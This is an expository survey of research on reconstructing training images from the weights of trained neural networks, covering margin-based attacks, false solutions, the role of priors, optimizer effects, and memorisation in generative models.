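*Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) discusses a 2015 attack on face recognition that searched for an image with a high score for a given class. Each class contained photographs of one person, so the image could look like that person. This works because the pictures in such a class resemble one another. A class such as "truck" includes trucks seen from the side, from the front and half hidden in grass, so the image that raises the truck score most may not look like any of them.

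A linear classifier with one weight per pixel shows why the result is a blend. Among all images of a given length, the one with the highest truck score is proportional to the list of weights. If the weights started at zero, they are a weighted sum of the training photographs, with trucks added and frogs subtracted. A deeper network's score can have several peaks, but a particular training photograph need not lie on any of them.

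Haim and colleagues ran model inversion 40,000 times on a network trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, varying the starting noise and settings. Most runs ended in similar blurry pictures, which they think are probably averages of each class. Other researchers guide the search with an image generator trained on public photographs. This makes the output look more realistic, but the realism comes from the generator. *TLDR*, a recent method that avoids such outside data, is designed to produce "training-like" images, a weaker goal than recovering the training images themselves.

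Each unit in the first layer of a fully connected network has one weight per pixel value, so one can also display its weights as a picture. Among the 1,000 units of the CIFAR-10 network, at most three or four resembled a training image.

### Why a few examples determine the weights

The method of Haim and colleagues relies on a theorem about where training ends up. Suppose a network has a single output $\Phi(\theta; x)$, which is positive for animals and negative for vehicles, and write the labels as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Then $y\,\Phi$ is positive when the network is right, and a larger value means that it is more confident. The usual loss for such a classifier is

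$$\log\left(1 + e^{-y\,\Phi(\theta;x)}\right),$$

which gets smaller as $y\,\Phi$ grows but never reaches zero. Once every training label is right, gradient descent can still lower the loss by making the weights larger, and it keeps doing so for as long as training continues. The weights never settle, but the proportions between them do.

Easy examples lose their influence as the weights grow, because once the network is confident, an example's pull on the weights is roughly proportional to $e^{-y\Phi}$. A photograph with $y\,\Phi = 10$ pulls about 22,000 times as hard as one with $y\,\Phi = 20$. If the weights grow until both outputs have doubled, the ratio is about 485 million. Eventually, only the training examples closest to the decision boundary, called the margin examples, affect the direction of the weights.

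Lyu and Li, and separately Ji and Telgarsky, proved a precise version of this. Under their conditions, the direction of the weights converges to a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,\Phi(\theta;x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i.$$

This problem asks for the smallest weights that give every example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. That is the same as asking for the largest margin that weights of a fixed size can achieve. A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for a solution, although it may not be the best one. The condition that matters here is called stationarity:

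$$\theta = \lambda_1 y_1 \nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_1) + \dots + \lambda_n y_n \nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_n), \qquad \text{with every } \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta;x_i)$ lists how fast the output on example $i$ changes with each weight. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ is zero for every example that is not on the margin.

With two weights and no hidden layer, the equation can be checked by hand. The output is $\theta \cdot x$, so the gradient is the input itself. Let the training inputs be $(2,0)$ and $(3,-1)$ with label $+1$, and $(0,2)$ with label $-1$. The smallest weights that meet the constraints are $\theta = (0.5, -0.5)$, and the outputs on the three inputs are 1, 2 and $-1$. So $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ are on the margin, and

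$$(0.5, -0.5) = 0.25 \times (2,0) - 0.25 \times (0,2).$$

The input $(3,-1)$ has a multiplier of zero and leaves no trace in the weights.

The theorem assumes that training proceeds in infinitely small steps and that at some point the network labels every example correctly. The network must also be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by a number multiplies its output by a fixed power of that number. ReLU networks have this property if they have no residual connections and no intercepts after the first layer.

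### Solving for the images

An attacker with the weights knows the left side of the stationarity equation and can compute the gradient for any image. The unknowns are the images and their multipliers. Haim and colleagues start with $m$ images of random noise, $\hat x_1, \dots, \hat x_m$, and $m$ random multipliers, and use gradient descent to minimise

$$\Big\|\theta - \sum_{j=1}^{m}\lambda_j\, y_j \nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;\hat x_j)\Big\|^2 + 5\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max(-\lambda_j, 0) + L_{\text{prior}}.$$

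The first term measures the mismatch with the weights, and the second penalises negative multipliers. The third penalises pixel values outside the allowed range, which is the method's only assumption about photographs. Unlike the attack by Loo and colleagues, the method does not need the starting weights, because the theorem describes only the final weights.

The attacker doesn't know the number of training images, $n$, or how many had each label, but an upper limit on $n$ is enough. Haim and colleagues use at least $2n$ candidates and assign each label to half of them, which is enough for any split between the two labels. A spare candidate can end up with a multiplier of zero, or two candidates can converge to the same training image and share its multiplier.

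ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, so the gradients in the mismatch also change in jumps, and gradient descent has no direction to follow on the flat stretches between them. Haim and colleagues therefore replace the jump in slope with a smooth curve when they compute the changes to the pixels. One search takes 100,000 steps, or about half an hour on a graphics processor. The outcome depends heavily on settings such as the step size and the scale of the starting noise, so they run 100 searches with randomly chosen settings.

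As in the random features model, a perfect match with the weights does not guarantee that the images are right. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) defines a "KKT set" as any set of inputs that solves the equation exactly, and the training set is only one such set. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Data Reconstruction: Identifiability and Optimization with Sample Splitting* that the weights determine the margin examples for some two-layer networks whose activation raises its input to the third power or higher. For a cubic activation and inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, however, their condition requires at least 4.7 million hidden units, or about 14.5 billion weights. The networks in the experiments are thousands of times smaller.

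### Twenty points and 500 photographs

Haim and colleagues first tried the method on 20 points around a circle, with alternating labels. They trained a three-layer network with 1,000 units per layer and searched with 100 candidates and no prior knowledge. The search recovered all 20 points, with some noise. Some candidates ended up elsewhere, but most of these had small multipliers, so the researchers could discard them without knowing the training points. Model inversion on the same network found seven of the points, which were at local peaks or troughs of the output.

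The image experiments used two networks, one trained to tell animals from vehicles on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs and the other to tell odd from even digits on 500 MNIST images. Both had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The CIFAR-10 network had about 4.07 million weights, and its training set had $dn = 1.54$ million pixel values. Even with 1,000 candidate images, each with a multiplier, the reconstruction had 3.07 million unknowns, fewer than the number of weights.

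The training procedure was chosen to match the theorem. It used the whole training set at every step, ran for a million steps, and started with first-layer weights of about 0.0001 in magnitude. The CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks both fitted every training label. Their test accuracies were 77.6% and 88.0%, so they were modest classifiers but had learned something general.

The search recovered dozens of photographs from each network, noisy but easy to recognise. The best matches were for images on the margin, as the theorem predicts. The method worked with similar quality after only 10,000 training steps. It still worked with training batches of 50 images, and with intercepts in every hidden layer, which break the homogeneity condition. The size of the starting weights mattered more. With the standard, larger starting weights, recovery was visibly worse even for 10 or 50 training images. Haim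 and colleagues suspect that small starting weights let training approach the theorem's limit sooner.

### Deciding what counts as a match

To score each recovered image, Haim and colleagues use the structural similarity index, or SSIM. It compares two images through small windows at the same position in each. For one window, with average brightnesses $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, spreads $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$, and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, the score is

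$$\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1} \times \frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows. Identical images score 1. If two windows have the same brightness and contrast, the score is roughly the correlation between their pixels, so it responds to edges and shapes more than to overall brightness.

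Buzaglo and colleagues, who extended the method in 2023, call a reconstruction good if its SSIM with a training image is above 0.4. They chose this threshold by eye. Almost all pairs above it looked alike, and so did some pairs below it. A reconstruction that scores 0.4 can still be very noisy, and the best scores in their display of 120 pairs were only about 0.66.

The matching uses the training set. The 100 searches produce 1,000 candidates each, giving 100,000 candidates for 500 photographs. For each photograph, Buzaglo and colleagues find the nearest candidate, average it with any others that are almost as close, and score the result. An attacker without the photographs couldn't do this and would have 100,000 pictures, many of them noise.

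So many comparisons could produce matches by accident, but two results make that explanation unlikely. The same procedure found no good reconstructions in networks with only ten units per hidden layer trained on 500 images. In larger networks, the good reconstructions were mostly of images on the margin, and accidental matches would not be concentrated there. Retraining the network without a recovered photograph and searching again would be a stricter test.

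### More classes, weight decay and other networks

Buzaglo and colleagues first extended the equation to more than two classes. The distance to the decision boundary is then the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A version with a separate multiplier for every wrong class recovered nothing, but the version with one multiplier per image succeeded.

In one experiment, two networks were each trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, one with two classes and the other with ten. The ten-class network gave 101 good reconstructions and the two-class network gave 40. The researchers think this is because more classes put more images on the margin. The counts vary a lot between experiments: another pair of networks, also trained on 500 images, gave 68 and 12.

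They also found a simpler route to the equation, through weight decay. Weight decay adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\text{WD}}\|\theta\|^2$ to the training loss, where $\lambda_{\text{WD}}$ sets its strength. When training reaches a point where the total gradient is zero,

$$\theta = -\frac{1}{\lambda_{\text{WD}}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \Phi}\, \nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_i),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The weights are again a weighted sum of gradients, but this follows from ordinary calculus and holds for any smooth loss. It doesn't require the weights to grow without limit, and the starting weights no longer need to be tiny.

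Weight decay is a standard way to limit the fitting of random labels, but at some strengths it allowed recovery of far more training images than the small starting weights had, with almost no change in test error. Buzaglo and colleagues also recovered images from networks trained to predict a number, with three different losses.

Haim and colleagues had failed to recover images from convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small filters across the picture. Buzaglo and colleagues recovered 19% of 500 training images from a convolutional network trained with weight decay, which had 32 filters of 3 × 3 pixels. A filter that small can't contain a photograph, so the attack must have combined information from many weights. Networks with filters 19 to 29 pixels wide gave almost no good reconstructions, and Buzaglo and colleagues don't know why.

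They then varied the network's size and the number of training images. The table gives the number of good reconstructions from two-class networks with two hidden layers.

| Units per hidden layer | Weights | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images | 300 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31,000 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 156,000 | 10 | 22 | 23 | 9 | 12 |
| 100 | 317,000 | 10 | 23 | 28 | 27 | 21 |
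| 500 | 1.79 million | 10 | 27 | 38 | 43 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 4.07 million | 10 | 26 | 40 | 54 | 49 |
| *Pixel values in the training set* | | *31,000* | *154,000* | *307,000* | *922,000* | *1.54 million* |

The threshold of $dn$ weights is for recovering the whole training set, and it does not predict these numbers well. The network with 100 units has about a fifth as many weights as the 500 images have pixel values, yet it gave 21 good reconstructions. Those 21 images have only about 65,000 pixel values in total. The largest network has 26 times as many weights as 50 images have pixel values, but it gave good reconstructions of only 26 of the 50. This method can be expected to recover only the examples with nonzero coefficients in the equation.

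The largest test used 5,000 images from CIFAR-100 and a network with 10,000 units per hidden layer, or about 132 million weights. Most of the images were on or near the margin, but only a few dozen were reconstructed with an SSIM above 0.4. Buzaglo and colleagues think that a better search might recover many more.

### Recovered images and memorised labels

The recoverable images are the ones hardest for the network to classify, those that lie on the margin or have high loss. Images with high memorisation scores, such as a truck half hidden in grass or a frog with the wrong label, also tend to be hard, so the two groups should overlap without being identical.

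In a linear classifier at the theorem's limit, an example off the margin has a memorisation score of exactly zero. Its multiplier is zero, so training without it gives the same weights, which label it correctly. An example on the margin can also score zero. In the two-weight case, $(2,0)$ is on the margin. Training without it changes the solution to about $(0.17, -0.5)$, which gives $(2,0)$ an output of 0.33. This is positive, so the label is still correct. The original weights include this input scaled by a quarter, but its label is not memorised.

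With weight decay, an image can be prominent in the weights even if the network gets its label wrong. For squared error, an example's multiplier is proportional to how far the output is from the label. If weight decay stops the network from fitting a mislabelled image of a frog, the error on that image stays large, and so does the image's contribution to the weights. Buzaglo and colleagues recovered images from networks that had not fitted all their training labels.

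Label memorisation and recovery were both higher with ten classes than with two. Test accuracy was 77% with two classes and 32% with ten, so if both networks fitted all their labels, their average memorisation scores were about 0.23 and 0.68. The number of good reconstructions rose from 40 to 101. But the number of classes affects both memorisation and recovery, so this doesn't show that one causes the other. In experiments by Balle and colleagues, training for longer raised label memorisation and made their attack fail.

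### Larger photographs and more practical networks

These networks were all trained on small pictures, and even the best of them classified new pictures poorly. Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, attacked more accurate classifiers. In transfer learning, a developer uses a large public network to turn each photograph into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and then trains a small classifier on the embeddings. Oz and colleagues trained such classifiers on 100 photographs of food or of wildlife, each 224 × 224 pixels, with embeddings of 768 numbers. Seven of their eight two-class models had test accuracy above 95%, and the other had 85%.

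Their attack first applies the method of Haim and colleagues to the small classifier to recover embeddings. It then searches for an image that the public network would turn into each embedding. This search takes about half an hour per image. Many of the recovered images clearly resembled training photographs in content, and as before, the best came from examples near the decision boundary.

The classifier can't hold these photographs in full. It has about 385,000 weights, enough for the 76,800 numbers in the 100 embeddings but far fewer than the 15 million pixel values in the photographs. The public network and the model that keeps the image looking natural supply the remaining detail. For CLIP, one of the public networks, Oz and colleagues used an image generator in the second stage, and the weaker results were sometimes natural-looking pictures of the right kind of thing that didn't match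 the original. The experiment is good evidence that the classifier stores embeddings of some training photographs, but weaker evidence that it stores the photographs themselves.

Oz and colleagues also looked for a way to choose candidates without the training set. Their searches produced 25,000 to 50,000 candidate embeddings per model. They grouped similar embeddings into clusters and turned a representative of each chosen cluster into an image. Some of these images matched training photographs. A plausible reason is that searches from different starting points reach similar embeddings only where the weights tightly constrain the result.

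Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Dynamics to Reconstruct Training Data from Deep Neural Networks*, attacked ResNet-18 after fine-tuning it on small subsets of CIFAR-10. Their attacker needs the network's starting weights as well as its final ones. The attacker trains a copy of the network on noise images, compares the copy's final weights with the real ones, and adjusts the images to reduce the difference, repeating the whole training run for every adjustment. Tian and colleagues recovered most of the training images this way. If the attacker doesn't know the learning rate, trying several and keeping the one whose mismatch falls fastest works nearly as well. On a three-layer network trained on 100 images, the average structural similarity (SSIM) was 0.34, compared with 0.14 for the method of Loo and colleagues.

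Networks with built-in symmetry are harder to attack. Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks*, studied networks that give the same answer for an image and its mirror image, or for rotated copies. A photograph and its mirror image then satisfy the equation equally well, and the search often drifts towards an average of the two. Once a candidate is symmetric, gradient descent keeps it symmetric. Generating candidates with an untrained convolutional network, which favours natural-looking images, helped considerably on MNIST.

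These experiments have grown little in scale. *ImpMIA* (2025) notes that attacks based on the margin theorem had worked only with training sets of up to a few thousand examples, and mostly on simple fully connected networks. In 2026, Shen and colleagues still used only 100 to 500 images and networks with 1,000 units per hidden layer, and Tansley and colleagues used at most 100 CIFAR-10 images.

Shen and colleagues tried to improve the search. When a candidate gets stuck, their method splits it into two copies shifted slightly in opposite directions, each with half the multiplier, if this lowers the mismatch. Of the 25 best reconstructions from a network trained on 100 CIFAR-10 images, 21 improved. Images that the original search had recovered badly hardly changed. Without splitting, the images got better and then worse while the mismatch kept falling, so an attacker who sees only the mismatch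 would not know when to stop.

*ImpMIA* uses the same equation for membership inference. The attacker already has a pool of images and looks for those that best satisfy the margin conditions. For each CIFAR-10 image, the attacker has to find only one unknown multiplier, whereas reconstruction must also find 3,072 pixel values.

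## Why a recovered input may be wrong

The attack by Haim and colleagues searches for images and multipliers that reproduce a classifier's weights. The training images on the margin do this, at least approximately, but other images might too. Haim and colleagues left open why the search should end at real training images, especially when it assumes only a range of pixel values. They offered a counting argument. Each weight gives one equation, and the network has more weights than the training set has pixel values, so there are more equations than unknowns, though many of those equations can be redundant.

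### Merging and splitting

*No Prior, No Leakage*, by Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, shows how to turn a training set into other solutions of the same equation. In a ReLU network, each input makes some units active, meaning they output a positive number, and the rest output zero. For inputs that activate the same units, the gradient in the equation is a fixed matrix times the input, plus a fixed vector. If a group of these examples also shares a label, the equation depends only on the sum of their multipliers and the sum of their inputs, each scaled by its multiplier.

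Suppose a training input $x = (1, 2)$ has a multiplier of 4. Replace it with $(1, 3)$, with a multiplier of 3, and $(1, -1)$, with a multiplier of 1. Then

$$3 \times (1, 3) + 1 \times (1, -1) = (4, 8) = 4 \times (1, 2),$$

and the multipliers still add up to 4. If all three inputs activate the same units, the weights fit the false pair exactly as well as they fit the real input.

Suppose the real input $(1, 2)$, with coefficient 4, is split into $(1, 3)$ with coefficient 3 and $(1, -1)$ with coefficient 1. A unit with weights $(2, 1)$ and no intercept is active on all three inputs, with totals of 4, 5 and 1. Its contribution is $4 \times 4 = 16$ before the split and $3 \times 5 + 1 \times 1 = 16$ after it. A unit with weights $(0, 1)$ would rule this split out, because its total is 2 on the real input and $-1$ on $(1, -1)$, where it switches off. So an input can move only until some unit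 switches on or off.

Merging, the reverse operation, replaces two examples that have the same label and activate the same units with their average, weighted by the multipliers. The two examples can be any distance apart, because the average of two inputs that activate the same units also activates those units. An attacker might therefore recover a blend of two truck photographs that fits the weights as well as the originals do.

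Counting weights can therefore overstate how much the equations reveal about the training images. A two-layer network with 1,000 units and CIFAR-10 inputs has about 3.07 million weights, each of which gives one equation. If all the training images had the same label and activated the same units, those equations would fix only 3,073 numbers: one weighted sum of images and one total multiplier. Real training sets activate many different combinations of units, so the equations contain more information than that, but the number of weights doesn't show how much more.

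An attacker could detect some splits by checking the network's output, since the outputs on margin examples differ only in sign. If the unit with weights $(2, 1)$ were the whole network, its output would be 4 on the real input but 5 and 1 on the false pair. The attack by Haim and colleagues omits the condition on outputs because the attacker doesn't know what the output on the margin should be.

### Directions that leave no trace in the weights

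Refael and colleagues prove that if a two-layer ReLU network satisfies the equation exactly and its training inputs do not span the whole input space, then for any distance $r$ the equation has a solution in which every input is more than $r$ away from every training input. These false inputs all lie on the margin, so checking the network's output on them does not reveal that they are false.

The proof relies on each first-layer unit's weights being a weighted sum of training inputs. A direction $h$ perpendicular to every training input is therefore also perpendicular to every unit's weights, so adding any multiple of $h$ to an input changes no unit's total. The same units stay active and the output stays the same. Each training input $x$ can therefore be split into $x + \alpha h$ and $x - \beta h$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ arbitrarily large.

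The condition on the data is easy to meet. Five hundred CIFAR-10 photographs span at most 500 of the input space's 3,072 dimensions, which leaves at least 2,572 directions perpendicular to all of them. If the data lie only near a lower-dimensional space, the false inputs can still move, but by a limited distance.

A careful attacker could usually recover the training photograph from these particular false solutions, however. The picture $x + \alpha h$ is the photograph $x$ with an unrelated pattern added. Since the first-layer weights are weighted sums of training inputs, the attacker can usually work out from them which directions the training set spans and remove everything else from each candidate, which leaves $x$. The theorem proves that the equation alone doesn't determine the training set, but the weights may still determine it.

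### What happens when the attacker knows less

A search won't necessarily end at a false solution just because one exists. To test whether it does, Refael and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 1,000 units on 500 random points in 784 dimensions, all at distance 1 from the origin. They then ran the attack from starting points at various distances. An attacker who knows the scale of the data would start at distance 1, so other distances represent weaker prior knowledge.

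The five best reconstructions got worse as the starting distance moved further from the true one. The final mismatch with the weights was between 330 and 332 in every run, so an attacker could not have used it to choose the best run. The splitting argument suggests that this is because parts of the starting noise that cancel in the weighted sums have no effect on the mismatch. Gradient descent therefore leaves them in place, and a distant start contains more of them.

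However, the theorem concerns exact solutions, which have zero mismatch. With a mismatch of 330, the searches may have got stuck before reaching any solution. The experiment is good evidence that the result depends on the starting point, but weaker evidence that the searches found false solutions.

The other experiment used the CIFAR-10 network trained by Haim and colleagues. It was meant to imitate a network whose training images all had the same number added to every pixel, so that an attacker would search the wrong range of pixel values. With a shift of 0.5, the attack recovered vague features of a few training images, and with a shift of 5 it recovered nothing recognisable. Many outputs looked like averages of several photographs, as merging would produce. Refael and colleagues suggest a secret shift as a defence, though they don't prove that it is secure.

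The network in this experiment was trained on unshifted images, and then the intercepts in its first layer were edited so that it would give shifted images the same outputs as before. This edit doesn't preserve the equation. Suppose a unit trained on a single input of 2 has a weight of 2 and an intercept of 1. The equation requires the ratio of the weight to the intercept to equal the ratio of the input to 1, and it does. After a shift of 5, the input is 7, and the edited unit has a weight of 2 and an intercept of $1 - 2 \times 5 = -9$. The equation now requires a ratio of 7 to 1, but the ratio is 2 to −9. So the shifted images generally don't solve the equation for the edited network, and the attack might have failed even with the right prior. Training a network on shifted images would be a fairer test.

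Haim and colleagues recovered 20 points on a circle without prior knowledge. This is consistent with the theorem about perpendicular directions because those points span the whole plane.

### Does longer training help the attacker?

Haim and colleagues report that training for more passes over the data improves reconstruction, as one would expect from the margin theorem, which describes the limit of endless training. However, their own comparison gives this claim little support. When they trained a network on 500 CIFAR-10 images, the training loss fell about a thousandfold, from 0.0039 after 10,000 passes to 0.000004 after a million, but they describe the quality of the reconstructions as "very similar".

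Refael and colleagues argue that closer convergence makes the attack harder. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mismatch that remains when one puts the real training set into the equation, so longer training should make $\varepsilon$ smaller. Choose a direction, and let $\gamma$ be an upper limit on how far any training input extends along it. They prove that a training input $x$ can split along this direction into points at least as far away as

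$$\min_j \frac{|w_j \cdot x + b_j|}{\varepsilon + \gamma\,|v_j|\,(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n)},$$

provided that the new points keep the same label. Here $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the weights and intercept of unit $j$, $v_j$ is its second-layer weight, and the $\lambda$'s are the multipliers.

Suppose the numerator is 2 and the term with $\gamma$ is 0.1. If training reduces $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01, the distance rises from 10 to about 18, and it can never exceed 20. If $\gamma$ is zero, the same change raises the distance from 20 to 200. The other quantities also change during training, so this is only an illustration.

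The formula describes how far away a false solution can be, not how often a search will end at one. None of the experiments by Refael and colleagues varied the length of training. Their theorem concerns two-layer networks and an attacker with no prior knowledge, while Haim and colleagues attacked three-layer networks with a limit on pixel values, using 100 searches with starting scales from 0.000001 to 1. Longer training makes the real images fit the equation better, which could help an attacker who starts near the right answer. It could also give an attacker with no idea of the scale more ways to go wrong.

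*Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2026) is a newer paper that shares two authors with *No Prior, No Leakage*. It compares three optimisers, which are the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights. The three are stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is ordinary gradient descent on small batches, and two popular alternatives, Adam and Muon. Each optimiser pushes the weights towards a different limit, so the attacker has to solve a different equation for each. With 500 training images and no image prior, the pictures recovered from Muon networks were the closest to the originals. Those from SGD networks were coarser, and those from Adam networks were mostly unrecognisable.

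With Adam, a recovered input may be wrong because there are too few equations to determine it. In the limit that Habani and colleagues analyse, there are usually at most as many useful equations as margin examples, so 500 CIFAR-10 images would usually give at most 500 equations for about 1.5 million pixel values.

Muon's lead over SGD needs a different explanation. Habani and colleagues count how many independent facts about the weights each equation contains. For a network like the one trained by Haim and colleagues, their formulas give about 4 million for SGD and, in the simplest case, about 7,000 for Muon. This count would favour SGD, but Muon gets close to its limit much sooner. If speed is the reason for Muon's lead, getting closer to the limit helps the attacker, as Haim and colleagues expected. However, SGD was comparable on small training sets and did as well or better with some network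 designs.

To settle the question, someone could train one network, save its weights after 10,000, 100,000 and a million passes, and attack each copy in two ways. The first attack would use prior knowledge (the pixel limit and a well-chosen starting scale), and the second would use no pixel limit and start from several distances. Putting the real training images into the equation at each stage would show how close the network had come to its limit. If recovery improved with more training in the first attack and got worse in the second, both groups would be right about their own setting. If it improved in both, the extra room for false solutions would matter little in practice.

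### When the weights do determine the inputs

The activation function partly determines whether false solutions exist. Shen and colleagues analyse two-layer networks in which each unit raises its total to a fixed power. If the power is 1, the weights determine only one weighted sum of the margin examples, and nobody can recover the individual inputs from that sum.

Squaring gives more information, because it fixes a table of the products of every pair of input values, summed over the margin examples. This table changes when $(1, 2)$ is split, because the sum of the squares of the second value goes from $4 \times 4 = 16$ to $3 \times 9 + 1 \times 1 = 28$. But the table is the same for the pair $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ as for the pair $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$, if all four have the same label and multiplier. In both pairs, the squares of each value add up to 1 and the products of the two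 values add up to 0.

Cubing separates them, because the cubes of the first values add up to 1 for the first pair and to $0.216 - 0.512 = -0.296$ for the other. Shen and colleagues prove that with a power of 3 or more, the weights of a network at the exact limit determine every margin example. The proof requires that all inputs have length 1, that none is a weighted sum of the others, and that the network has enough sufficiently varied units. For cubing, that means at least $d(d+1)/2$ units, which is 55 for inputs of 10 values but 4.7 million for CIFAR-10. They have not extended the proof to networks that are only close to the limit.

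A search can miss the solution even when it is unique. One remedy, sample splitting, uses the same operation that produces the false solutions. A candidate stuck between two training images resembles a merged example, and splitting it lets the search separate the two. In an exact ReLU network, a small split that leaves the same units active would not change the mismatch the search tries to reduce. Splitting can work in the attack by Haim and colleagues because that attack replaces ReLU's jump in slope with a smooth curve.

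Shen and colleagues prove that the process reaches a point where neither small changes to the pixels nor further splits would help much, but such a point need not be the training set. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the results depended so heavily on the settings that one search often gave only a few reasonable pictures.

Tansley and colleagues reach a positive result for networks with a random, frozen first layer. Data that occupy only some of the possible directions make recovery easier in these networks, whereas they make it harder in the theorem by Refael and colleagues. This is because trained units have weights built from the training inputs, so they don't respond to an added pattern perpendicular to those inputs. Frozen random units respond to every direction, so the pattern changes the features and the attacker can detect it. If the attacker also knows the smaller space that contains the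 data, its dimension replaces $d$ in the number of units that the proof requires. For 100 photographs, which span at most 100 directions, this lowers the requirement by a factor of about 30.

In practice, the attacker has to estimate that space from the first-layer weights. Tansley and colleagues found that, on artificial data, searching the estimated space worked as well as searching the true one.

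Their proof also assumes that all inputs have the same known length. This rules out splitting one input into two, because no point on a sphere is an average of two other points on it. In a ReLU network, though, one pair of inputs can sometimes still be swapped for another. For example, $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $(0.6, -0.8, 0)$ have the same lengths and sum as $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$. If all four activate the same units and have equal multipliers, the weights are equally consistent with either pair.

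The results are therefore compatible, because they cover different networks and different assumptions.

| | Activation | Hidden units | Assumptions about the inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refael and colleagues | ReLU | Any number | They don't span the whole space | False solutions exist at any distance |
| Shen and colleagues | Third power or higher | At least $d(d+1)/2$ | Length 1, none a weighted sum of the others | The weights determine the margin examples |
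| Tansley and colleagues | Bounded, such as tanh, after a frozen random layer | At least on the order of $dn^4$ | Equal known length, a minimum distance apart | Every training input has a candidate near it |

The image classifiers that Haim and colleagues attacked used ReLU and 1,000 units per layer, so neither positive result covers them.

### What a prior adds

When several sets of images fit the weights, prior knowledge determines which set the search returns. How much this weakens the evidence depends on what the prior contains. Haim and colleagues used a range of pixel values and a starting scale, neither of which contains a picture. When their search turns noise into a recognisable copy of a training photograph, the picture must therefore have come from the weights, even if other solutions exist. False solutions are mainly a problem for an attacker who doesn't have the originals and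 can't check the outputs against them.

Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Reconstruction*, searched for images that would reproduce a network's weights if it were trained on them. They attacked two networks that sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into two classes. One was a linear classifier, and the other had a hidden layer of 6,144 units and about 19 million weights. They started the search from random noise, from the real training images, and from CIFAR-10 photographs the network had never trained on. The table gives the average squared distance between the real weights and those the recovered images produced.

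| Starting images | Linear classifier | One hidden layer | Recovered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0011 | 0.00006 | Noise |
| Real training images | 0.0014 | 0.0017 | The training images, or close copies |
| Other CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.0030 | 0.0064 | The photographs the search started from |

Noise matched the weights best in both networks. The fit was close in every case, so an attacker who started from the other photographs would have recovered sharp, natural pictures that matched the weights well but were all wrong.

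Runkel and colleagues explain that a search for training images can return the wrong ones if it only requires the loss to have almost no gradient. Training stops changing the weights when the gradient is that small, but any image that the network labels correctly with great confidence also gives almost no gradient. The search can therefore accept any such image, even one image repeated many times. This explanation does not carry over directly to the equation that Haim and colleagues use, in which the gradients have to add up to the weights, not to zero.

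They therefore also tested Buzaglo and colleagues' extended version of that attack. When it started from unseen photographs, it mostly returned pictures like those photographs, although it recovered one real training image. When it started from a blend of a training photograph and an unseen one, the result was usually closer to whichever made up more than half of the blend.

Starting from noise was safer, but it still left doubt about whether an output matched a training image. At most three outputs looked like natural images when the noise had a standard scale, but many more did at the carefully chosen scale that Buzaglo and colleagues had used. Runkel and colleagues then ranked the outputs by their similarity to real training images and displayed five plausible ones. Four were in the top ten and the other was 51st, but nobody could tell which one was 51st without the training set. They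 chose these five as an illustration, so the example doesn't give an error rate.

They conclude that this uncertainty preserves some privacy. The protection is weak, because an attacker whose list contains some real portraits has still obtained them and can try to confirm which ones are real in other ways.

An image generator is a stronger prior than a starting photograph because it can produce a convincing picture from very little information. Suppose the weights reveal only that a training image showed a large vehicle against a green background. The generator can add wheels, long grass and a number plate because these are typical of the photographs it was trained on, even though none of them came from the weights. Repeating the search helps, as it did for Schwethelm and colleagues, but a detail that stays the same in every run, such as a truck's wheels, may still come only from the generator.

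## Models that generate text or images

Language models and image generators output the same kind of data they train on, so a training input that such a model has stored can appear in its output. A classifier does not output images, so an attacker has to search for images that fit its weights.

Researchers have found input memorisation in several kinds of model. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019) studied autoencoders, which are networks that learn to copy their input. When an autoencoder was repeatedly fed its own output, the result could end up as a training image. The same year, Carlini, Liu and colleagues planted random numbers in the training text of language models, which then gave those numbers unusually high probabilities. In 2021, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted passages of training text from GPT-2, a public language model. In 2023, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues used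 diffusion models to generate many images for each training caption, then looked for captions whose images were nearly all alike. Some of these images were near-copies of training photographs. Researchers have also recovered training text from deployed commercial systems, including pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT, as described in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026).

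### When the label is the next word

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. Training turns the sentence "The truck stood half hidden in long grass" into a series of examples. In one, the input is "The truck stood half" and the label is "hidden". In the next, the input is "The truck stood half hidden" and the label is "in".

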